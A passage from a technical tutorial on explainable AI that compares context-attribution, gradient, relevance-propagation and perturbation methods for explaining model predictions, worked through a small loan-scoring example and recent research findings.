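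Training AT2 takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of a single run, and the accuracy is comparable to that of a surrogate fitted to each answer separately. Compared with a method that needs 32 runs per answer, AT2 saves computation overall after about 2,000 answers. However, it needs access to the model's internals. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also uses attention. On one dataset, it took about 10 seconds to trace an answer to the responsible passages, with precision and recall of 0.95, while TracLLM took over 100 seconds and reached 0.80.

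Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that an algorithm can estimate every leave-one-out score with a number of runs that doesn't grow with the length of the context. It fades passages out gradually instead of deleting them, measures how the output responds in random directions, and works out each passage's effect from these measurements. For an error of about ε, the number of runs grows in proportion to

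√(log(1/ε)) / ε

The proof assumes that the output responds smoothly enough to the fading. Each run takes more computation than an ordinary one because it includes gradients and higher derivatives. The only test used one prompt with 12 passages and a model of about a billion parameters. Liaw and colleagues call it a proof of concept and note that removing the 12 passages one by one may be faster.

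### What a low score means

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares four methods on three language models and three datasets.

| Method | How it scores passages | LDS across models and datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Sparse linear surrogate | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| AttriBoT | Fast approximation of leave-one-out | 0.75 to 0.94 |
| TracLLM | Step-by-step search | 0.64 to 0.82 |
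| TokenShapley | Shapley-style values for individual words | 0.11 to 0.56 |

The LDS favours ContextCite because ContextCite fits its formula to the same kind of random removals that the LDS tests. Trinh and colleagues therefore also tested whether the top passages were enough to answer questions correctly, and TracLLM usually did best. With the largest model, TracLLM's top three of the six passages produced the same gain in accuracy as the full context. Removing those three lost only 44% of that gain, because the other passages could partly replace them, much as "good" could replace "beautiful".

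A passage may also score near zero even though it states the fact in the answer, because the model learned that fact in training and gives the same answer without the passage. To test this, the researchers trained each model further on the source of some of the passages and compared the rankings before and after. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. When they used the scores to guess which passages the model had already learned, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

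Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful, which seems too harsh. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to find the passages that cause a statement, and if removing a passage changes nothing, that passage didn't cause the statement. The low score is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the documents don't support the answer. Reading the passages is a better way to check for support, and running the model once without any documents shows whether it can give the same answer without them.

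## Explaining one prediction with gradients

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values need many runs of the model on altered inputs. An analyst who has a network's weights can instead get a slope for every input feature from one forward and one backward pass. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Explainable AI techniques [2/3]*, an article for the French data protection authority, describe a network that scores how likely a picture of 28 by 28 pixels is to contain the digit 0. The gradient of this score is a list of 784 slopes, one per pixel. Colouring each pixel by its slope produces a heat map called a saliency map.

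### The plain gradient and gradient times input

The plain gradient scores feature i by its slope:

sᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient times input multiplies this slope by the feature's actual value:

sᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient × input treats the model as a linear formula whose weights are the model's slopes at the input x, and reports what each feature adds to the formula's total. Like the plain gradient, it takes one backward pass.

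For applicant A, the input to the hidden unit is 1, so the unit is on the rising part of the ReLU and the gradient is (2, 3, 3). A's features all equal 1, so gradient times input gives the same three numbers. They add up to 8, but A's score is 5. The difference of −3 comes from the constant −1 inside the ReLU, which the model multiplies by 3. This constant belongs to no feature, so gradient times input leaves it out. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called FullGrad that also counts such constants, which would bring the total back to 5.

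For applicant B, the input to the hidden unit is exactly 0, where the ReLU has a kink. More savings would raise the score at a rate of 3, and less would not change it, so there is no single slope. Common software such as PyTorch sets the ReLU's slope to 0 at the kink, which makes B's gradient (2, 0, 0). This gradient misses the effect of more savings, the one change that would get B the loan. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) sets the slope to 1 in a derivation, which would make B's gradient (2, 3, 3). Gradient times input gives 0 for savings under either convention, because B has no savings.

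Trained networks rarely operate exactly at a kink, but they often have saturated units, which are in a flat region where the slope is close to 0 even if the output depends heavily on the feature.

The product formula 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3 gives all eight applicants the same scores as the network, but its gradient at B is (2, 0, 3), which does include savings. Replacing the network with this formula would therefore change B's explanation but no one's score, because gradients depend on how the model behaves between the inputs that occur. This matters less for pixels, which have many shades, than for yes-or-no facts. For the loan model, an analyst would do better to switch each fact and rerun the model.

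### SmoothGrad

Slopes can vary sharply between pictures that look identical. Berkouk and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers made invisible changes to an image and so altered its heat map while the prediction stayed the same. SmoothGrad reduces accidental variation of this kind by averaging the gradient over N noisy copies of the input:

sᵢ = (1/N) · Σₙ ∂f/∂xᵢ at x + gₙ

The noise gₙ comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each noisy copy requires one backward pass. For B, the noise puts the hidden unit above its kink half the time, so the average gradient is (2, 1.5, 1.5). Savings now get some attribution, but so does credit history, which B already has.

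The analyst has to choose σ, much as a LIME user has to choose a kernel width. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that there is no criterion for tuning such settings without a known right answer.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients uses slopes from the whole straight path between a baseline b and the input x. In practice, the analyst takes m steps along the path, with one backward pass per step:

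sᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ at b + (k/m)·(x − b)

On the path from zero to applicant A, all three facts rise together from 0 to 1. The hidden unit is off for the first half and on for the second, so the slope for savings averages 1.5. The scores are (2, 1.5, 1.5), which add up to 5 and equal the Shapley values for the same baseline. With enough steps, the scores always add up to the difference between the outputs at the two ends of the path, so their total can be used to check whether more steps are needed. Five steps give (2, 1.8, 1.8), which add up to 5.6 instead of 5, so five are too few.

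Wang and colleagues cite a proof that Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input if scaling the model's input scales its output by the same factor. The loan model doesn't meet this condition. Doubling A's facts would raise the formula's result from 5 to 13 instead of 10, because the constant inside the ReLU doesn't double.

| Method | Question it answers | Backward passes | Applicant A | Applicant B |
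|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | What would a slight change to each fact do? | 1 | 2, 3, 3 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Gradient times input | What does each fact add if the slopes here hold everywhere? | 1 | 2, 3, 3 | 2, 0, 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | What would slight changes do, on average, near this input? | N | 2, 2.76, 2.76 | 2, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | What separates this applicant from one with nothing? | m | 2, 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 0, 0 |
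| Integrated Gradients from A | What separates this applicant from A? | m | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, −3 |

With A as the baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes B's whole shortfall to savings. The zero baseline hides this, as it does for Shapley values.

Expected Gradients averages over many baselines by drawing a random baseline and a random point on its path for each backward pass. With all eight kinds of applicant as baselines for B, the network gives (1, 0, −0.75) and the product formula gives (1, 0.375, −1.125). They differ because the path to B from an applicant with only savings passes through people with some savings and some credit history, for whom the two formulas disagree. Integrated Gradients therefore also depends on how the model behaves between real inputs.

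### Grad-CAM

Heat maps of single pixels are often too noisy to read. Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works with larger areas by combining gradients with activations. A convolutional network, the standard design for classifying images before transformers, has layers made of channels. Each channel Aₖ is a grid of activations that shows where in the picture some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last such layer and computes

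wₖ = average over the grid of ∂f/∂Aₖ

map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ)

Grad-CAM combines the activations of a chosen layer, which show where each pattern is, with gradients that show how much each pattern matters for the chosen class. It needs one forward pass and one backward pass, which can stop at the chosen layer. An earlier method, CAM, worked only on networks with a particular pooling layer.

Berkouk and colleagues show a Grad-CAM map for a network that recognised a tabby cat, in which some of the cat's stripes stand out. The map is coarse because, on a 14 by 14 grid, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a photograph 224 pixels wide. The final ReLU also removes any evidence against the class.

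The loan model has no grid, but we can calculate the same product for its hidden unit. The result is 1 × 3 = 3 for A and 0 for B. This shows that the unit added 3 points to A's score, but it doesn't show which facts turned the unit on.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among its own inputs, until it reaches the input features. If unit j computes zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢ·wᵢⱼ + bⱼ and has relevance Rⱼ, the common rule gives input i

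Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢ·wᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) ] · Rⱼ

Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Ignoring ε, A's score of 5 splits into 2 for the job and 3 for the hidden unit. Credit history and savings each contribute 1 to the unit's value and the constant contributes −1, so the value is 1. Credit history and savings therefore each get the full 3, and the constant gets −3. The result for the three features is again (2, 3, 3). Arras and colleagues note that the relevances add up to the output only if a network has no such constants.

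Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain two operations that this rule doesn't cover. The first multiplies attention weights by other values, and the second rescales activations by their standard deviation. An early solution treated the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants. A later variant, AttnLRP, splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors, so some of it also flows back through the attention weights. Arras and colleagues show how to compute both versions in a single backward pass, as gradient times input with a few modified slopes.

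Arras and colleagues observe that relevance propagation explains the output itself, but only by treating parts of the network as linear. Plain gradients don't need this assumption, but they explain how the output would change rather than its actual value.

### Does the heat map depend on the model?

Saliency maps can look convincing even if they have little to do with what a network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests to detect this. In the parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the top layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. In the data test, they trained a second network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. If the maps stay the same, they cannot reflect what the network learned. They mainly tested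 Inception v3, a photograph classifier, but also used small networks for images of digits and clothes.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, also failed. The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

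With gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. In the loan model, changing the job's weight from 2 to −2 would leave a map of absolute values unchanged, even though the job would now lower the score.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) had already replied to an earlier version of the study in *A Note About*. They are two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their objection is easy to check. About 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero whatever the network's weights are, so two maps of absolute values will agree closely. When they left out the black pixels, the rank correlation fell to about 0.4, roughly what they got by multiplying the image by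 random numbers. With the signs included, it fell to 0.

Later work questioned these tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both pass when each picture contains two objects and only one determines the label. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that the similarity measure favours noise, so a method that returns random maps would get an excellent score. They also showed that after the top layers are randomised, the lower layers still respond to the same parts of the picture, so a faithful map should change only partly. When they tested the methods by covering parts of the image instead, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the effect on the output much better than the gradient methods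 that had done well under randomisation.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two fixes for these sanity checks in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One averages each explanation over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, and the other checks whether the map becomes more disordered after the whole network is randomised. Averaging narrowed the gap between methods slightly, from about 0.50 to 0.46 on one network. No method was consistently best under the second test.

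Researchers still use randomisation, but rarely alone. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows why the similarity measure must be chosen carefully. After full randomisation of an image transformer, one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests that almost nothing had changed. Yet the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting at least one randomisation check along with measures of faithfulness and stability. This seems right, because a method that passes a randomisation check may still be wrong. A method that fails one should not be used to support claims about what a model has learned.

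### Gradients on large language models

A language model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. A slope can be calculated for each of these numbers, but not for the token itself. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to apply gradient times input to embeddings. The analyst picks a target, such as the log-probability of an output token, and multiplies each embedding number by the target's slope with respect to that number. A token's score is the sum of its products.

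Computing gradients takes only about as much work as running the model forward, so gradient times input on a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes roughly the work of two forward runs. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps takes the work of about 100 runs, and removing the tokens one at a time takes 1,001. For the gradient methods, explaining each token of a long answer separately multiplies this work. A backward pass also needs more memory, because the computer has to keep the activations of every layer.

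The advantage can disappear when the features are whole sentences, because ContextCite's 32 runs cost less than 50 steps of Integrated Gradients.

Researchers usually compare fidelity by removing text in order of its score and recording how the output changes. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), for instance, removes the highest-scoring prompt sentences first and tracks how quickly the probability of the original output falls.

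In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in a softer version of this test, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. Suppose one method scores four words 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and another gives the squares of these numbers. Both rank the words identically, but the test keeps an average of 2 words for the first method and 1.12 for the second, so their results will differ. Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to whatever power makes the average number of kept words the same for every method.

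One study compared gradient, attention and perturbation methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The study's own method, which combines gradients with attention, did well when the test removed the important words, but no method was best overall when the test kept them instead. Value Zeroing, the perturbation method in the comparison, needs many forward runs, and this extra computation did not give it a clear lead.

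The task can matter more than the choice between gradients and perturbation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scored the internal components of language models instead of their input words, giving each method about 2,000 backward passes. It evaluated each method by how well the highest-scoring components preserve the model's performance.

| Method | Four grammar tasks | Four arithmetic tasks |
|---|---|---|
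| Gradient times input | 1.10 to 1.26 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.10 to 1.27 | 0.91 to 1.20 |
| AttnLRP | 1.09 to 1.25 | 0.72 to 1.19 |
| The paper's own method, which learns the scores | 1.12 to 1.65 | 1.26 to 1.89 |

Gradient times input worked as well as the other gradient methods on grammar but was nearly useless on arithmetic. Testing it only on grammar would not have revealed this weakness.

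*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) studied models of gene activity, some of them built on language models, and found relevance propagation more faithful than Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and an attention method on every architecture. But papers that introduce a method tend to rank it best. Arras and colleagues report that this was true of the original papers on LRP for transformers, AttnLRP and a rival called ALTI-Logit, and that nobody had compared ALTI-Logit with LRP. Removing the top-scoring words from a few of one's own prompts is therefore a worthwhile check before trusting any of these rankings.

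### When the model returns only text

These methods all need access to the network's internals. If a service accepts numbers and returns a score, an outsider can still estimate slopes with one extra query per feature. Raising B's savings from 0 to 0.01 would raise the network's score from 2 to 2.03, which gives a slope of 3, where the software reported 0. If the service accepts only yes-or-no inputs, the smallest possible change is to switch the whole fact, which is occlusion.

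An interface that accepts and returns only text rules out even this estimate, because there is no small step from one word to another and the reply is text rather than a score. The reply may also change between runs, so the outsider has to collect several to measure an effect. With 20 replies to the full prompt and 20 more after removing each of 100 sentences in turn, a single explanation takes 2,020 replies. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes perturbation as prohibitively demanding for generated text and proposes a surrogate that needs no access to the model's internals. Asking the model which sentences it used takes fewer queries, but the paper warns that the model may invent a plausible answer.

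An outsider could also compute gradients on an open model that gives similar replies. These gradients would explain the open model, which may rely on different parts of the prompt than the original model does. They can still suggest which few sentences to try removing from the original model's prompt, so the test requires fewer replies.

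## Why per-input methods disagree and how to choose among them

For Applicant A's job, credit history and savings, occlusion gives (2, 3, 3), LIME with a kernel that halves the weight for each changed fact gives (2, 2, 2), and Shapley values with a zero baseline are (2, 1.5, 1.5). So a steady job is the least important fact, as important as the others, or the most important, depending on the method. All three calculations are correct, and they explain the same score from the same model.

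### How common disagreement is

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used per-input methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They wanted the methods to give the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. They didn't expect the raw values to match, since 24 of them thought these were not comparable between methods.

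The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of features that two explanations have in common among their top k:

feature agreement = |top k of explanation 1 ∩ top k of explanation 2| / k

For applicant A and k = 2, occlusion's top features are credit history and savings. The top Shapley features are the job and either credit history or savings, which tie. The two lists share one of their two features, so the agreement is 0.5. Three stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The last two measures compare the order of a set of features that the user picks.

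Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on four datasets: COMPAS records, German loan applications, news sentences and photographs. They increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilized, so random variation between runs probably explains little of the disagreement.

For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but neither of the first two methods agreed with either of the last two. On news sentences, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP when the features were large segments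 of the picture, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad when they were single pixels.

In a separate survey, 25 people saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of their reasons were that one method had a better theory or a more recent paper, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because an accurate explanation of a biased model should look wrong to a sensible person.

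Of the 14 survey participants who had met disagreements in their own work, 12 (86%) described resolving them with an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or having no way to decide. Because the sample is so small, this is better evidence that good practice was lacking in 2022 than of how many practitioners lacked it.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) applied the same six measures to three more tabular datasets and again found disagreement. For networks trained in the usual way on housing data, SmoothGrad and LIME put 56% of feature pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected for two random rankings. Repeated runs of the same method can also give different results. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes differences between SHAP runs that persist even with improved estimation, including for predictions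 the model makes with high confidence.

### Eight methods as one calculation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all fit a linear model g to the complex model f around the chosen input x. They write this as

g\* = the g in G that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) over ξ drawn from Z

Here G is the set of linear models, and ξ is a random disturbance that changes x into a nearby input. The distribution of ξ, Z, defines the neighbourhood, and the loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f there. The methods differ only in Z and ℓ. Some compare the outputs of f and g by squared error, while others compare their slopes, which the paper calls gradient matching.

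| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features | The input plus normally distributed noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | The same | Slopes |
| Plain gradient | The same, with the noise shrinking to nothing | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | The input scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | The input scaled by a factor very close to 1 | Slopes |
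| LIME | The input with random features set to zero, weighted by closeness to the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | The same, weighted by the number of features kept | Outputs |
| Occlusion | The input with one feature at a time set to zero | Changes in output |

The table explains why the gradient methods in the earlier study fell into two groups. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad add noise to the input, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients scale the input towards zero.

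Grad-CAM and relevance propagation don't fit this scheme. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* covers more methods by tracing disagreement to five choices: what a missing feature means, which reference to use, which path to follow from the reference to the input, how to perturb the input, and which quantity to pass back through the network. Anyone with two conflicting heat maps can start by listing these choices for each. They should also check that both maps explain the same model, because attributions can differ between models whose predictions agree, as *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) describes.

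### No free lunch

If methods fit different neighbourhoods, one might hope to find an explanation that works in all of them. Han and colleagues prove that this is impossible unless the model is as simple as the explanation. Let d(f, G) be the worst error of the best possible g:

d(f, G) = minimum over g in G of the maximum over all inputs of the loss between f and g

Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood of an input, its largest error in some other neighbourhood of that input is at least d(f, G).

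To prove this, we find the input where the explanation g\* is most wrong. The error there is at least d(f, G), because no g has a worst error smaller than this. We then use the points on the straight line from x to that input as the new neighbourhood. It contains the input, so its largest error is also at least d(f, G).

For the loan model, we can calculate the errors for everyone. Each method's numbers for A give a linear formula for the score. For occlusion, the formula starts from A's score of 5 and subtracts the value of each missing fact. The table shows how far each formula's results are from the true scores.

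| Formula from A's explanation | Two applicants with both credit history and savings | Four applicants with one of them | Two applicants with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: −3 + 2·x1 + 3·x2 + 3·x3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| LIME: −1.33 + 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Shapley: 2·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5·x3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Occlusion is exact for A and for everyone who differs from A by one fact, including B. The Shapley formula gives B a score of 3.5, which would be an approval, instead of 2, but it is correct for applicants with neither credit history nor savings. No linear formula can keep every error below 0.75, so d(f, G) is 0.75 if the loss is the absolute error. The global surrogate in the fourth section reached this limit, with an error of 0.75 for every applicant.

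Despite the theorem, some explanations fit better than others once the analyst fixes a neighbourhood and a loss. The neighbourhood in the proof may also extend to inputs far from the one being explained, and the error may be large only there. A failure on a very different applicant may not matter to someone who only wants to know what happens near applicant A.

### A test on a model that is already simple

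Han and colleagues propose a recovery test for choosing among the methods. If the complex model is itself linear, the explanation should recover that model, because an exact answer exists.

Suppose a bank scores people by 2·h + s, where h is a grade for credit history and s a grade for savings, both from 0 to 1. An applicant has h = 0.2 and s = 0.9. The methods split into two groups:

| Methods | Credit history | Savings |
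|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion (all with zero as the baseline) | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The first group returns the weights and passes the test, while the second returns the weights times the input and fails it. The two groups also rank the features in opposite orders, even though this model is among the easiest to explain.

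For continuous inputs, Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first group, or Integrated Gradients and gradient times input without the final multiplication by the input. For binary inputs, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, because slopes make no sense when there are no values between 0 and 1. For other discrete inputs, such as a number of credit cards, they recommend none of the eight methods. Switching a feature between its actual value and zero can miss what happens in between. If the output rises and falls but is the same at both values, the feature seems to have no effect. The analyst would have to design a method that also tries the other values.

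They tested the theory on World Health Organization (WHO) data about life expectancy, with 2,938 records and 20 features, and on 9,871 applications for home equity lines of credit (HELOC), with 24 features. On 100 test inputs from each dataset, the existing software gave nearly the same results as their general formula. For a linear regression on the WHO data, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the model's weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input returned the weights multiplied by the input. A logistic regression on the HELOC data gave similar results.

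They also changed the features that each method rated least important, expecting little effect on the output if the ratings were right. When they set these features to zero, the five methods that return weights times input did best. When they added normally distributed noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Which method does best therefore depends partly on how a researcher tests the explanations.

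The recovery test seems too strict as a general rule, because the weights and the weights times the input are useful for different purposes. Someone deciding what to improve needs the weights, which show that a small improvement in credit history raises the score twice as much as the same improvement in savings. The weights times the input show how the bank arrived at the total, with savings supplying 0.9 of this applicant's 1.3 points. The test is most useful for finding out which of the two a piece of software reports, and running it on a small linear model takes a few minutes.

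Recovering the model also doesn't show which features relate to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that gradients, LIME, Shapley values and many other methods assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help the model correct another feature. For example, a model that estimates body weight from a scale reading should subtract the weight of the person's clothes, even if heavier people don't wear heavier clothes.

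The loan model has binary inputs, so the rule excludes the gradient methods and leaves LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, the three that disagreed about A at the start of this section. All three would recover a linear model at A, so that test doesn't help choose among them, and the choice depends on the neighbourhood. Occlusion suits someone who wants to know the effect of losing one fact, and Shapley values suit someone who wants to divide the whole difference from a baseline among the inputs. LIME is a compromise whose meaning depends on the kernel.

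For B, the zero baseline is a problem again because it never changes B's savings. None of the three methods can recover the weight of savings unless the analyst switches facts on as well as off.

### What attributions cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can work out from an attribution what the model would do if one feature changed. Its results cover methods that are both complete and linear, such as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input x and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

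The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be continuous around x, and the baseline must include values outside the small range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bends outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this second condition.

Suppose the user wants to tell apart two behaviours near x, such as a score that rises with savings and one that falls. Specificity is the chance of a correct verdict when the first behaviour holds, and sensitivity is the chance when the second does, both for the least favourable model. For any rule that uses only a complete and linear attribution,

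specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no such rule can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near x but have the same attribution. With a single feature, this is easy to see:

| Savings grade | Score under model 1 | Score under model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 (applicant) | 1 | 1 |
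| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Any complete method gives savings an attribution of 1 in both models, because the score is 1 for the applicant and 0 for the baseline. But more savings would raise this applicant's score under model 1 and lower it under model 2. The plain gradient distinguishes the two models, since it is 2 in model 1 and −1 in model 2. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature.

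A guarantee that covers the least favourable model is demanding, and the methods might do better on real networks. To test this, the researchers trained 10 networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They then checked these predictions by moving each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a feature, and few people want to know about a single pixel.

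The results undermine inferring the effect of a change from the size or sign of an attribution. They don't show that Shapley values fail at their purpose, which is to divide a difference from a baseline. Nor do they show that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, since the theorem would hold even if all complete and linear methods gave identical numbers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* nevertheless cites them for this claim.

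The theorem doesn't directly cover the original loan model, because that model's inputs are yes-or-no facts, but B's zero attribution for savings could lead readers to make the same mistake.

The remedy Bilodeau and colleagues suggest is to define the task precisely and query the model. To find out whether an output is sensitive to a feature, the analyst tries n random values of that feature within a distance δ and looks for a change. If the model's output never changes faster than L per unit, the test raises no false alarms, and its chance of catching an effect of size ε is

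1 − (1 − 2ε / (L·δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance of detecting an effect of 0.01 within a distance of 0.05. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the researchers estimate that a chance above 90% requires about 20,000 queries. For applicant B's question about savings, one query is enough.

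### Averaging methods or training for agreement

Averaging conflicting explanations from different methods combines different quantities, and the result measures none of them. This differs from averaging repeated runs of one method, which reduces the random error in an estimate of one quantity. When the methods differ, the ranking also depends on which ones the analyst includes. For applicant A, the average of occlusion, LIME and the Shapley values is (2, 2.17, 2.17), which puts the job last. Leaving out occlusion gives (2, 1.75, 1.75), which puts the job first.

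Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that an explanation is useful. For B, occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline agree with one another and with the plain gradient as common software computes it, but all four miss the savings.

*GRANITE* (2026) takes a more promising approach and looks for regions of the input space where explanations agree. Among applicants with a long credit history, the loan score is 2·x1 + 3·x3. If the analyst compares A only with others in this group, occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all give the job 2 points and savings 3. Dividing the population this way removes disagreement caused by interactions, but methods can still disagree about correlated features. *GRANITE* includes an example where conditional and interventional explanations differ for a feature that enters the model linearly.

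Schwarzschild and colleagues change the model instead. During training, they minimise

(1 − λ) · prediction error + λ · disagreement between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to agreement. On the housing data, λ = 0.5 raised the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training didn't target, rose from 56% to 79%. On an electricity-price dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The networks remained more accurate than linear models on all three datasets.

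The researchers added random features with no predictive value to check that the explanations had not become uninformative. On the electricity data, LIME put at least one of these features in its top five for 11.8% of inputs under ordinary training and 9.1% with λ = 0.5. By this measure the explanations didn't get worse, but nobody tested whether people made better decisions with them.

The training also made the networks more nearly linear, which explains part of the gain in agreement, since the methods differ less on simpler models. Linearity can't be the whole explanation, because networks that became similarly linear through weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, showed almost no gain. The recovery test suggests why, since even on a perfectly linear model the plain gradient returns the weights and Integrated Gradients returns the weights times the input.

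A bank building a new model could reasonably use this kind of training if it also checks the result by querying the model directly. It wouldn't help B, whose refusal came from the old model.

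## Finding interactions between features

The financial adviser wants to know whether savings help only people with a long credit history. An attribution can't show this, because it gives each feature one number and so splits a joint effect among the features that produce it. Against a zero baseline, applicant A's Shapley values are 2 for the job and 1.5 each for credit history and savings. A lender that used the formula 2·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5·x3 would give A the same score and the same Shapley values, but its customers would gain 1.5 points from savings regardless of their credit history. The adviser therefore couldn't use A's attributions to tell the two lenders apart.

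Single-word scores have the same problem. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score one word at a time give positive scores to "never" and "fails", although each word is negative on its own.

### Interaction, correlation and the output scale

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. If they don't interact, Friedman notes, the model can be written as a sum of two functions, each of which ignores one of the features. The loan score can be written this way for job and savings, but 3·x2·x3 can't be for x2 and x3.

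*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) stresses that correlation is a property of the data, while interaction is a property of the model. Credit history and savings are independent in the loan model's original population, but they interact in the model. If they matched for 98% of applicants and the bank used 2·x1 + 3·x3 instead, they would be strongly correlated but would not interact.

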